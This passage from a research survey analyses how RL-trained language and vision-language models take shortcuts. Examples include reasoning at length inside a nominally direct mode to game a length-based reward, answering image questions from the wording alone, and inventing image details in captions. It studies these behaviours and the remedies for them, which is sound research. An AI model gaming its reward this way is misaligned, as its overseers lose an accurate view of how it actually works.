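Balancing prevented the collapse but lowered accuracy on both models and lengthened DeepScaleR's responses. Skipping the second stage left the other model at 47.6% accuracy, so that stage mattered. Some of that model's gain probably came from additional training on mathematics rather than from learning when to reason at length. DeepScaleR started from the same model and had already been trained on the same 40,000 problems, and AutoThink raised its accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

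Thinkless changes a different part of the update. Fang and colleagues first trained a model to imitate both a long and a short answer to each question, with an opening token that sets the mode. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a correct short answer earned 1, a correct long one somewhat less, and any wrong answer −1. Their ordinary version of GRPO averages the update over all the tokens in a response, so the mode token has a weight of about 1/1,000 in a 1,000-token answer and about 1/6,000 in a 6,000-token answer. Within 120 updates of this version, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses in an update were long.

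The weaker updates from long responses, which Fang and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so if the long answers to a question do better than average, the short ones do worse by the same total. If answers within each set have similar lengths, both sets push the policy towards long answers, whatever their weights. But short answers do best on easy questions, and averaging by length gives those questions more influence than hard ones because their answers are shorter.

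The remedy gives the mode token a fixed weight of 1/1,000, regardless of response length. The share of long responses first rose, because they were more accurate, and then fell as the short ones improved. A weight of 0.5 made the policy choose between modes sooner. Fang and colleagues warn that this can lead the policy to assign a question to the long mode before the short mode improves on it.

| Test | Original model | Thinkless | Share of long answers |
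|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.0%, 18,063 tokens | 27.3%, 7,099 tokens | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1%, 5,675 tokens | 81.8%, 2,555 tokens | 52% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8%, 3,029 tokens | 94.6%, 1,144 tokens | 26% |
| GSM8K | 83.5%, 1,919 tokens | 84.2%, 624 tokens | 13% |

The share of long answers follows problem difficulty well, but the model loses about four points on MATH-500. Token counts are a poorer measure of whether a model has learned to choose when to reason at length. On AIME, the average token count fell by 61% although the model never used its short mode, so the whole reduction came from shorter reasoning.

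*HiPO* (Deng, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) starts with demonstrations that match each question to a mode. It samples answers to the question in both modes and keeps the mode that succeeds more often, preferring the direct one when the two are close. During reinforcement learning, HiPO scores the choice of mode separately from the answer and compares each answer only with others in the same mode. A bias term raises the average reward of direct answers by 1% of the average for thinking, but only when direct answers trail by no more than that.

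The bias term is therefore close to a tie-breaker. On the easy questions in the example, direct answers are five points less accurate, so HiPO would favour thinking, whereas AutoThink's reward gives much less weight to lost accuracy and strongly favours answering directly.

| Training of Qwen3-8B, average of seven tests | Accuracy | Tokens | Thinking share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with thinking only | 73.8% | 12,667 | 100% |
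| Demonstrations in both modes | 76.8% | 11,304 | 78% |
| Both modes, then ordinary GRPO | 77.0% | 11,049 | 79% |
| Both modes, then HiPO | 78.4% | 8,842 | 63% |

HiPO used thinking on 98% of AIME 2024 problems but only 12% of HumanEval's programming problems. Ordinary GRPO didn't collapse after the mixed demonstrations, so these results are better evidence that HiPO saves tokens than that it prevents collapse. The separate scoring seems to matter, since removing either part of it lengthened responses on AIME 2024 by about 20%. Deng and colleagues tried several sizes of bias and found that 1% gave the best balance.

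Forcing the policy to use a mode is a more direct way to keep that mode from disappearing. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that draws half of each group's rollouts in each mode, so the two modes can be compared within every group. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) instead keeps the choice of mode close to random early in training by rewarding randomness in the mode token alone.

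### Reasoning at length inside the direct mode

AutoThink counts a response as direct if the model closes its reasoning immediately, even if the model then reasons at length in its answer. If the model does this and is as accurate as it would be with thinking, it earns $3p - 1$, or 1.85 on the easy questions in the example and 0.50 on the hard ones. The average is 1.175, which is higher than the intended policy's 1.10. This is reward hacking, because the model is rewarded for answering directly while still reasoning at length.

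Tu and colleagues list this as a limitation, and one of their tests suggests its extent. When they forced the fully trained 1.5B model to use its direct mode on every problem, it scored 50.9% with 4,722 tokens, almost the same as when the model selected the mode. Before training, the same test gave 37.5% with 2,528 tokens, so training may have improved the direct answers, but it also made them nearly twice as long.

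In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in the model from AutoThink's first stage. On AIME 2024, its supposedly direct answers averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking responses. In one example, the model closed its reasoning, carried on with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then closed its reasoning again.

One remedy, published in January 2026, sets a separate length cap on direct answers for each question. A thinking response ends with a written solution, which normally contains no further exploration. The training procedure sets the cap at twice the average length of these solutions across the group's thinking rollouts, or at 1,000 tokens if the group has none. If the solutions average 400 tokens, a direct answer may use up to 800. A direct answer over the cap earns a reward of −2, even if it is correct.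 An earlier method, AdaptThink, used a single cap for all questions, which works less well because long reasoning about an easy question can take fewer tokens than a plain solution to a hard one.

To test the cap, Gan and colleagues also trained with AutoThink's starting reward and no cap. Without the cap, the share of direct answers containing words typical of reasoning rose from 3.9% at step 100 to 17.9% at step 300 and 94.2% at step 500. With the cap, it was 5.1% at step 500. A model can reason without using those words, but direct answers were also shorter with the cap. They averaged 837 tokens over five mathematics tests, against 2,570 for AutoThink's final model. Thinkless's direct answers were shorter still, at 402 tokens, but its warm-up used about 2 million demonstrations, roughly 50 times as many examples as its reinforcement learning.

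With the cap, average accuracy rose from the original model's 37.0% to 41.0%, and average response length fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. The model answered only 1.7% of AIME 2024 problems directly, compared with 13.3% for AutoThink's final model, so most of the reduction again came from shorter reasoning. A policy could raise its own cap by padding the written solutions in its thinking responses, since nothing limits their length. The short direct answers suggest that this hadn't happened by the end of training.

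### Leakage without a bonus for the direct mode

Reasoning can also spread into the direct mode when the reward favours neither mode. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO entirely in their direct mode, where the prompt contains an empty block in place of the reasoning. The reward depended only on the final answer. On 90 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its use of reflective words such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per response.

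Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model had learned new mathematics or had begun to use reasoning it already had in its thinking mode. They identified the eight directions in the network's internal activity that best separate the original model's two modes. While the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its activity along those directions with the original model's. Accuracy fell from 0.411 to 0.244, which removed 75% of the gain, and responses shrank from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Replacing activity along eight directions chosen for their general variability removed 22% of the gain, and doing so along eight random directions had almost no effect.

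The 75% is approximate because each accuracy comes from 180 responses and has a standard error of nearly 0.04. Other evidence supports the conclusion. Zhu and colleagues scaled up the changes that training had made to the model's weights, without training it further. Accuracy rose to 0.72 but never passed the 0.74 that the original model reached in thinking mode. When they tripled the changes, about half of the responses contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although no block was open. The marker appeared near the end of the response, where it would appear in thinking mode.

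GRPO seems to favour this change because reasoning improves accuracy. Among responses to the same question, the correct ones resembled the original model's thinking slightly more than the wrong ones did. A single update on these responses moved the model towards its thinking mode, while an update with the advantages shuffled within each group moved it slightly the other way. The reward measured correctness accurately, so this model wasn't exploiting a mistaken label as AutoThink's model did. But the reward didn't account for the length of the reasoning, which is the reason for having a direct mode.

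### Changing the questions instead of the reward

All these remedies change the reward, the sampling or the update. The alternative is to change the mix of easy and hard questions. In the example, the mix strongly affects which strategy earns the most reward.

| Share of easy questions | Always thinking | Never thinking | Thinking only on hard questions | Reasoning inside the direct mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
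| 25% | 0.613 | 0.125 | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.650 | 1.100 | 1.175 |
| 75% | 0.838 | 1.175 | 1.400 | 1.513 |

Always thinking earns more reward than never thinking until about 55% of the questions are easy, and less after that. If a policy can't yet tell easy questions from hard ones, adding easy ones can therefore replace a collapse into always thinking with a collapse into never thinking. A mix near 55% would remove most of the pressure toward either and give the policy time to learn to distinguish the questions, but the right share changes as accuracy in each mode improves. AutoThink's balancing has a similar effect and adjusts with every batch.

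No published experiment appears to have varied the share of easy and hard questions and measured how often a model chose each mode. Tu and colleagues did not select their 40,000 problems by difficulty, and suggest doing so in future work. The closest experiment concerns the length of reasoning. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, kept the moderately easy problems that developers often discard and gave them extra weight. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, matched its baseline accuracy on AIME 2025 with solutions nearly half as long, although the reward contained no explicit length penalty. But they also cut off every response at 16,000 tokens and gave no reward for unfinished answers. This limit itself penalises long reasoning, so the easy problems may account for only part of the effect.

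There is also evidence that training on hard questions affects behaviour on easy ones. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning lengthened responses even to problems the model already solved every time, and attributes this to habits the model learned on hard problems. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) instead varied the share of direct answers among demonstrations. Using two direct answers for every thinking answer, rather than equal numbers, shortened direct answers on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 761, while accuracy in the thinking mode stayed stable.

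Changing the mix of easy and hard questions wouldn't remove the second shortcut. Reasoning inside the direct mode earns 0.15 more than the intended policy on every easy question and the same on every hard one, so it earns more on average with any mix that includes easy questions. A task that distinguishes the two policies would have to make the hidden reasoning fail, for example by cutting off direct answers after a few hundred tokens, much as MemOCR's shrunken picture makes a uniform page unreadable. The limit would have to suit each question, or the model would lose reward for direct solutions that are simply long.

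## Answering from the question text without looking at the image

A vision-language model takes an image along with text. When developers train one by reinforcement learning, the verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a policy that works out the answer from the wording of the question earns the same reward as one that uses the image. Several remedies alter the training images, but this discourages the shortcut only if ignoring the image reduces the reward.

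### How a question gives away its answer

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Thinking with Deltas* from models they trained and then tested without images. One question asked which statement about making ammonia was wrong. The text stated that the reaction gives off heat, and the rest could be worked out from ordinary chemistry. Another question gave the perimeter of a square as 20 and asked for the area of a shaded parallelogram. The model calculated 12.5, found that this wasn't among the options, and chose 25, which was correct.

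While a model still reads images badly, it can earn more reward by guessing from the text than by looking at the image. Suppose it reads a diagram correctly 60% of the time and then reasons correctly 80% of the time, so it solves 48% of the problems by looking. If it can get 55% right from the wording and answer options alone, GRPO reinforces answers that ignore the diagram. If it read diagrams correctly 90% of the time, it would solve 72% of the problems by looking and earn more reward than by guessing.

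### Testing trained models without the image

Gao and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K, a collection of visual reasoning questions. They trained one with GRPO and the other with DAPO, a variant that skips tasks on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. They tested both on six sets of mostly mathematical questions, with the real image, with a plain black or white image, and with no image. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

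| Model | Real image | Blank image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.0 | – | – |
| Trained with GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| Trained with DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

Without images, the GRPO model kept 94% of its accuracy and scored 15 points higher than the untrained model did with images. The DAPO model lost no accuracy without images. It scored half a point higher, but that gain is too small to mean much.

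Gao and colleagues conclude that training had turned the models into "blind reasoners". However, the first row gives no scores for the untrained model without images, which leaves two possible readings. If that model would have scored 40%, training improved its reasoning and left its use of images as slight as before, but if it would have scored 25%, training made it rely on images much less. The closest evidence favours the second reading, since hiding patches of each image cut the untrained model's average from 42.9% to 27.5%. But a partly hidden diagram can mislead a model more than a missing one, so this drop may overstate the effect of removing the images.

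*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems that Gao and colleagues also used as a test. Gao and colleagues' GRPO model scored 40.2% with real images and 37.8% with blank ones. Ye and colleagues trained the same starting model on Geometry3K itself, and its accuracy fell from 48.3% to 12.5% when they replaced the test images with a gray canvas. The two groups used different training questions, but they probably also posed or marked the test questions differently, because even the untrained model's scores with real images differed (33.8% and 23.5%). The size of the effect therefore remains unsettled.

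A score without images also has to allow for lucky guesses. If $a_{\text{image}}$ and $a_{\text{blind}}$ are accuracy with and without the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing, Ye and colleagues measure the share of accuracy that survives as

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

On BLINK, a test of visual perception, an untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, it scored 46.5% with images and 39.4% without. Dividing the score without images by the score with images gives similar shares for the two tests, 83% for BLINK and 85% for MathVerse. After the correction, the shares are 27% and 66%.

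Newer models can still answer many test questions without seeing the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that 2,190 of 4,751 questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five commercial models, though with five attempts per question, many of these could be lucky guesses. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 points on one medical test and by 77.3 points on questions about documents. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), without images, Gemma4-31B scored 100% on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, but accuracy on other tasks fell by up to 60 points.

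Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably expose the shortcut. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses "mirage" for an answer that appears to describe an image when there is none. Gao and colleagues found an example in which the model invented the heights of the bars in a bar chart and still gave the right count.

### Training with blank images

Testing a model with blank images shows whether it uses images, but not whether it learned anything from them, so Ye and colleagues also removed images during training. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model on Geometry3K for 100 steps in four conditions, with three runs of each. The untrained model scored 17.5% with real images and 9.0% with gray ones, and the table gives the improvement in percentage points.

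| Shown with each training question | Tested with real images | Tested with gray images |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | +23.8 | +1.9 |
| A written caption | +17.1 | +2.4 |
| Nothing | +13.7 | +1.5 |
| Gray canvas | +12.5 | +1.4 |

Training on gray canvases achieved about half of the improvement, but those models showed it only when given real images at test time. They had apparently become better at solving problems from what they could already see. Learning to format answers can't explain all of this, because gray training still achieved 51% of the improvement on the 497 of 601 questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 78%, from one run per condition.

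Benchmark scores can therefore rise a long way without the model learning to read images, and even while it gets worse at reading them. In two longer runs with real images, the smaller model's Geometry3K accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%. Over the same runs, its accuracy at finding a named point on a plot and reading off a coordinate fell from 45.5% to about 41%, counting only pairs where it got both images right. The longer training may not have caused this drop, because these runs also trained the image encoder, which the shorter runs left fixed.

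### Visionary-R1: a caption before the reasoning

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy that doesn't alter the images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 272,600 questions from 11 datasets. With ordinary GRPO, the model learned to write very short reasoning that was good enough for easy training questions but failed on harder ones. One test question showed a plot of shipment sizes and asked how many shipments had exactly 56 boxes. The model wrote that it needed to look for 56 in the plot, then answered 1, but the right answer was 0. Xia and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the model relied on patterns in the questions, although short reasoning alone doesn't prove that it ignored the image.

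Their version has to describe the image in detail, then reason, then answer. To check the description, the language part of the same model tries to answer the question from the caption alone. The total reward is

$$R = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{caption}}$$

where each part is 0 or 1. On the shipments question, the trained model listed all eleven values from the plot and correctly answered 0.

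The caption reward favours captions that contain the necessary facts, whether the model saw those facts in the image or invented them. The model reads the question before it writes the caption, so it could describe an imaginary image that fits its guess at the answer. Whenever the guess was right, the invented caption would earn the bonus.

| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
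|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| Imitating correct answers | 54.6 | 7.0 | 61.9 | 80.7 |
| GRPO | 61.8 | 20.3 | 54.3 | 78.6 |
| Visionary-R1 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 66.5 | 84.1 |

In smaller runs on single datasets, requiring a caption raised scores by 2.7 to 6.2 points over GRPO, and rewarding the caption added another 1.8 to 2.5. Both gains depended on the KL penalty. Xia and colleagues gradually reduced its weight during training, and with that schedule Visionary-R1 scored 64.6 on MathVista, compared with 59.6 for GRPO. With a fixed weight of 0.04, the scores were 60.9 and 59.0, and Visionary-R1's output degenerated into long, meaningless text partway through training.

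A smaller fixed weight of 0.008 produced a new shortcut. The model put a brief line of reasoning where the caption belonged and left the reasoning section empty. The caption check guards against this because its prompt instructs the checking model to reject any caption that contains explanations or answers.

Xia and colleagues cite the higher benchmark scores as evidence that captioning works, but report no test with blank images. The MMStar score is better evidence than the MathVista score. Ye and colleagues found that, without images, the untrained model answered 51.2% of MathVista's multiple-choice questions correctly but only 26.1% of MMStar's, where guessing gives 26.9%. Visionary-R1's 14-point gain on MMStar is therefore more likely to involve using the images. However, training the model to imitate correct answers, without captions, also raised its MMStar score by 9.5 points.

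### Noisy images with the same answer

*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) generates six rollouts from the original image and six from a copy with random noise, then compares all twelve in one GRPO group. Both sets are graded against the same answer, which is valid under optimality invariance as long as the model can still make out the picture. This teaches the model to reason the same way when the image is slightly degraded, but it doesn't make the image necessary, because a policy that ignores the image gives the same answers with or without noise.

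The update treats all twelve rollouts as if they came from the original image, although half came from a noisy version that the update does not use. The probability ratio therefore starts at 1, unlike the ratio Raileanu and colleagues analysed. Liu and colleagues limit the mismatch by fading out the noise during training. When they kept the noise constant, accuracy on Geometry3K ended at 43.9%, compared with 54.9% with fading and 51.4% for ordinary GRPO.

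Performance also depended on the starting noise level. It improved up to a level of 500, fell sharply at 550 and broke down at 600, where almost no noisy rollout earned a reward. When noise hides the image completely, a rollout that still answers correctly has probably guessed, and the update reinforces the guess.

The method averaged 58.5% over six tests, compared with 56.2% for GRPO with the same number of rollouts. To check whether any extra variety among rollouts would help as much, Liu and colleagues made GRPO's sampling more or less random. The best of five settings reached 56.7%, so the gain from adding noise to the image did not come from variety alone.

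That control separates the effect of the noise from that of generic exploration, but it doesn't distinguish better use of images from better reasoning. As evidence of better perception, Liu and colleagues cite HallusionBench, a test of visual errors, where their model scored 72.1% and the GRPO model 69.8%. They also compared the perceptual quality of the two models' reasoning, and theirs won more often. The main results include no blank-image test. To prevent guessing, they converted all the training questions from multiple choice to free form, which reduces the reward for answering without looking at the image. But the GRPO model trained on the same converted questions, so the conversion doesn't by itself explain the difference between the models.

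### Masked images with no answer key

*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) introduced PAPO, which hides part of the image and doesn't mark the model's answer to what remains. Instead, it adds a bonus to the training objective for making different predictions with the full image $I$ and the masked image $I_{\text{mask}}$:

$$\gamma\, \text{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid q, I) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\big]$$

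where $q$ is the question and $\gamma$ the weight of the bonus. A policy that ignores images makes the same predictions in both cases and gets no bonus, so PAPO does penalise the shortcut. But the bonus measures how much the predictions differ, not whether the model read the image correctly. A model could increase it by writing nonsense whenever part of the image was missing. PAPO subtracts two further terms that grow with the randomness of the predictions, which makes this less attractive.

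Gao and colleagues combined the two ideas by rewarding predictions that change when patches of the image disappear and penalising predictions that change under noise. They also retrained the earlier methods on the same data. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Mathematical tests | Medical tests |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0 | 70.4 |
| NoisyRollout | 62.0 | 69.8 |
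| PAPO | 63.7 | 72.4 |
| Gao and colleagues, noise only | 63.0 | 73.0 |
| Gao and colleagues, masking only | 64.0 | 74.3 |
| Gao and colleagues, both | 65.2 | 76.4 |

Image noise doesn't affect a policy that ignores the image, so the gain from training with noise alone is a rough measure of how much general regularisation contributes. On the medical tests, that gain was 2.6 points over GRPO, compared with 3.9 for masking alone, so blocking the shortcut accounts for only part of the improvement. The two effects are harder to separate in mathematics. When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of each alteration, they reported identical scores on all six tests for the strongest masking, the strongest noise and the full method.

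The best amount of masking depended on the subject. Hiding 60% of the image worked best for mathematics. On medical images, increasing the masking from 20% to 60% lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 71.4%, probably because the patches covered small details needed for a diagnosis.

Gao and colleagues did not run their blank-image test on their own method. They cite the method's higher scores as evidence of better visual understanding, along with 50 cases in which another model, Gemini-3-Pro, judged its reasoning more faithful to the image. The mathematical scores are weak evidence, because a GRPO model scored 58.3% on the same tests when the images were blank.

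### Small edits that change the answer

Ye and colleagues edited the image to change the right answer without changing the question. In one example, a plot shows eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. That point, K8, is at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the edited copy, K8 is at (6, −1), so the answer is 6. A policy that gives the same answer for both images can't get both right.

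The training set had 2,880 prompts generated from 720 such scenes. Some edits moved the point in question, some made a different point the lowest, and an equal number changed the picture without changing the answer. These last edits teach the model to ignore irrelevant changes. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly without the image in 0.3% of attempts, so guessing earned almost no reward.

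The model was trained with a standard reward, half for a correct answer and half for the right format. On new scenes with 20 points, more than any training scene had, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. When the test images were replaced with gray ones, the model got none of 200 questions right. This result slightly exaggerates how much the model depends on the image, because it answered 0 every time and no coordinate could be 0.

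A model that trained on gray canvases for 30 steps scored 38.5% with real test images, slightly less than before training. That may be only because almost every rollout on gray canvases fails, which leaves the model little to learn from. Ye and colleagues ruled this out with another control, in which they kept the real images and added a caption to each training prompt from which the model could usually work out the answer.

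Models trained with these captions earned about as much reward as those trained without them, with 97% to 99% of training answers correct by step 30. When tested on images alone, the models trained with captions improved by 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for those trained without. The scenes, questions and number of training steps were the same, so general regularisation can't explain the difference. Among these remedies, this is the clearest evidence that removing the shortcut makes a model learn to use the image.

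### Mixing edited scenes with ordinary questions

The plotted scenes are simple and artificial, so Ye and colleagues also mixed them with ordinary questions from ViRL39K and did one run per mixture. The table shows the results after 30 steps.

| Share of edited scenes | Gain on 20-point scenes | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 50.9% |
| 0 | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
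| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

With a one-third share, the mixture achieved more than 80% of the full gain. Accuracy on ordinary questions improved only about a quarter as much as it did with training on ordinary questions alone. Ye and colleagues describe this accuracy as preserved because it stayed close to the untrained model's.

The new skill carried over to plots that Ye and colleagues had built separately, but hardly at all to reading tables or marked values. Training on the mixture also barely changed how much the model relied on question text in ordinary tests. After the correction for guessing, the model kept 36% of its MathVista accuracy without images, compared with 37% before training, and 25% of its BLINK accuracy both before and after. One would expect this if the model learns to look closely at coordinate plots, which are easy to recognise, while answers based on wording still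 earn reward on ordinary questions.

Changing that would require editing the images behind the ordinary questions. VQA v2, a 2017 dataset of questions about photographs, set a precedent by adding complementary images to counter guessing from the wording. Such edits are harder to make and check in photographs than in generated plots, where a program has every coordinate and can compute the new answer.

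## Long-task agents that overlook evidence or stop early

An agent on a long task can overlook the one relevant line in its own record, much as a vision-language model can ignore an image. It can also finish before it has gathered enough evidence. Researchers have tried to correct both problems by adding training data, with mixed results. In one experiment, the same 1,000 examples either ruined a coding agent or left it unchanged, depending on how the training used them.

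### Pairs of nearly identical records

*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that had the relevant source file in view but deleted the definition of a variable that later code still used. The paper's method, ContextRL, trains a model on pairs of contexts that look almost alike, only one of which supports a given answer. For coding agents, each context is the record of a past rollout, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. The answer is a patch, the code change that fixed a bug. The model sees one patch and two records, and has to identify which rollout produced the patch.

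Xu and colleagues started from 66,000 recorded rollouts on software-repair tasks. They kept pairs of rollouts from the same version of a project in which the agents had changed the same function or class to fix different but related bugs. They hid the edits so that the model couldn't find the patch by searching for its text. GPT-5.4 then rejected pairs with giveaways, such as a large difference in length, and people checked the uncertain cases, leaving only 1,000 pairs.

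The task is hard for small models. On 200 such pairs, Qwen3-8B scored close to chance, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose reliably.

### One set of pairs, three kinds of training

Xu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, the coding agent Klear-AgentForge-8B and the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. For each model, they trained a baseline with GRPO on 8,000 ordinary repair tasks, giving a reward of 1 for a patch that passed every test.

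One alternative began with supervised training, in which the model learned to predict the letter of the correct record, and continued with GRPO on ordinary tasks. Another mixed the pairs into the GRPO tasks and gave a reward of 1 for the right letter. ContextRL itself kept GRPO for the repair tasks and added a small auxiliary loss for the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\text{clip}(\ell^+ - \ell^-,\, -5,\, 5)\big)$$

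Here $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the model's raw scores for the right and wrong letters, and $\sigma$ turns their difference into a probability. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.005 for Klear-AgentForge. Clipping stops the extra term from changing the model once the right letter's probability reaches about 99.3%.

The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, and on the related SWE-bench Lite.

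| Training | Klear, Verified | Klear, Lite | Qwen3-8B, Verified | Qwen3-8B, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 28.0 | 21.7 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Supervised training on pairs first | 6.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pairs mixed into GRPO | 27.6 | 21.7 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Auxiliary loss on pairs | 30.2 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the pairs alone don't help, and that the gain comes from the auxiliary loss.

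### Why the pairs failed as ordinary training data

Supervised training did teach the model to choose between records: both this method and the auxiliary loss reached 85% to 93% accuracy on held-out pairs. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse in coding to the format of the examples. The supervised examples taught the model to reply with one letter, but an agent in their setup must write a thought and exactly one command per turn, for up to 35 turns.

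Their experiments with images support this. They built 7,000 pairs of similar images and repeated the comparison on visual questions, which need only one reply. Supervised training did little harm in this setting. Its average over 12 tests was 51.5% with one model, against 51.4% for ordinary GRPO, and 63.9% against 64.1% with the other. A more direct check would be to train the coding agent on one-letter answers to unrelated questions. If it collapsed again, the cause would be the answer format rather than the pairs.

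Mixing the pairs into GRPO failed in a different way, with accuracy on held-out pairs staying near its starting level. Xu and colleagues attribute this to sparse reward. A reward of 0 or 1 gives the model nothing to learn from if it never samples the right letter, whereas the auxiliary loss compares the two letters directly.

This explanation is incomplete, because the model has only two letters to choose from. If it picks each letter half the time, more than 99% of groups of eight rollouts contain both a right and a wrong answer. Reward is sparse only if the model gives the same answer to a given pair almost every time but is right on about half of the pairs, for example because it nearly always picks the first record. Sampling the model's answer to each pair several times before training would show which case applies.

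Even if the model learns the task, the benefit is likely to be small. The pairs look nothing like repair tasks, so the policy can easily treat the two differently, and adding the pairs doesn't reduce the reward for careless repairs. Coding can improve only if a skill learned from the pairs carries over. The auxiliary loss has the same limitation.

Xu and colleagues also argue that the gain can't come from giveaways in the pairs, because the supervised version was generally the best at choosing records and the worst at coding. But damage to the agent's format would produce that pattern whatever the model learned from the pairs.

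### How much of the gain could be chance

On SWE-bench Verified, the auxiliary loss raised Klear-AgentForge's score from 28.0% to 30.2%, or from 140 solved tasks to 151. Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs, and coding agents' scores vary considerably from run to run.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran each agent ten times on the same 500 tasks without changing anything. One agent averaged 31.4%, with individual runs ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. Across twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5. They estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent.

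Those runs repeated only the test, so they don't measure the variation that training adds. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), though, three nearly identical reward-training runs of an 8B agent differed by only 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified.

If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a gain of 2.2 could easily be chance. Picking the best of three weights may also have inflated the gain. Xu and colleagues got scores of 28.2%, 30.2% and 28.2% with $\lambda$ at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, and adopted 0.005. Even if the weight made no difference, the best of three such scores would be expected to be about 1.3 points above their true average.

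ContextRL beat ordinary GRPO on all five long-task tests with both coding models and on all 12 image tests with two vision-language models. Klear-AgentForge improved most on finding a planted sentence in a long text, from 65.5% to 71.3%, which is close to the skill that the pairs should teach. The consistency of these results counts in ContextRL's favour, but all the tests of a given model compare the same two training runs, so one lucky run could raise several scores at once.

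The collapse after supervised training is far too large to be due to chance, and it happened with both coding models. The evidence that the auxiliary loss improves coding is much weaker. The mixed version's 27.6% is also consistent with a true gain of a point or two.

### Irrelevant text in an agent's observations

Surrounding the evidence with irrelevant text also makes an agent practise finding it. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, which studies how training in one environment affects performance in others. They used ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (finding a product in a simulated shop), Sokoban (pushing a box to a target on a grid) and SciWorld (laboratory tasks).

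In ALFWorld, the researchers inserted 16 to 25 sentences about irrelevant objects, such as a cracked bowl. In Sokoban, they added eight lines about unreachable objects outside the grid. WebShop needed only a few advertisements or useless product details per page. The researchers advise increasing the amount until performance in the training environment drops significantly, because too little has no visible effect and too much makes the task hard to learn.

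They began from two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Version A had been through 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, and version B had been trained to imitate recorded rollouts from every environment except Sokoban. The inserted text appeared in every rollout for version A and in half of the rollouts for version B. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, in environments that the agent did not train on at this stage. It lists results for training without the inserted text first, then with it.

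| Version and training environment | Tested on ALFWorld | Tested on WebShop | Tested on Sokoban | Tested on SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before this training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | – |
| A, ALFWorld | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – |
| A, WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – |
| A, Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – |
| B, before this training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
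| B, ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| B, WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| B, Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

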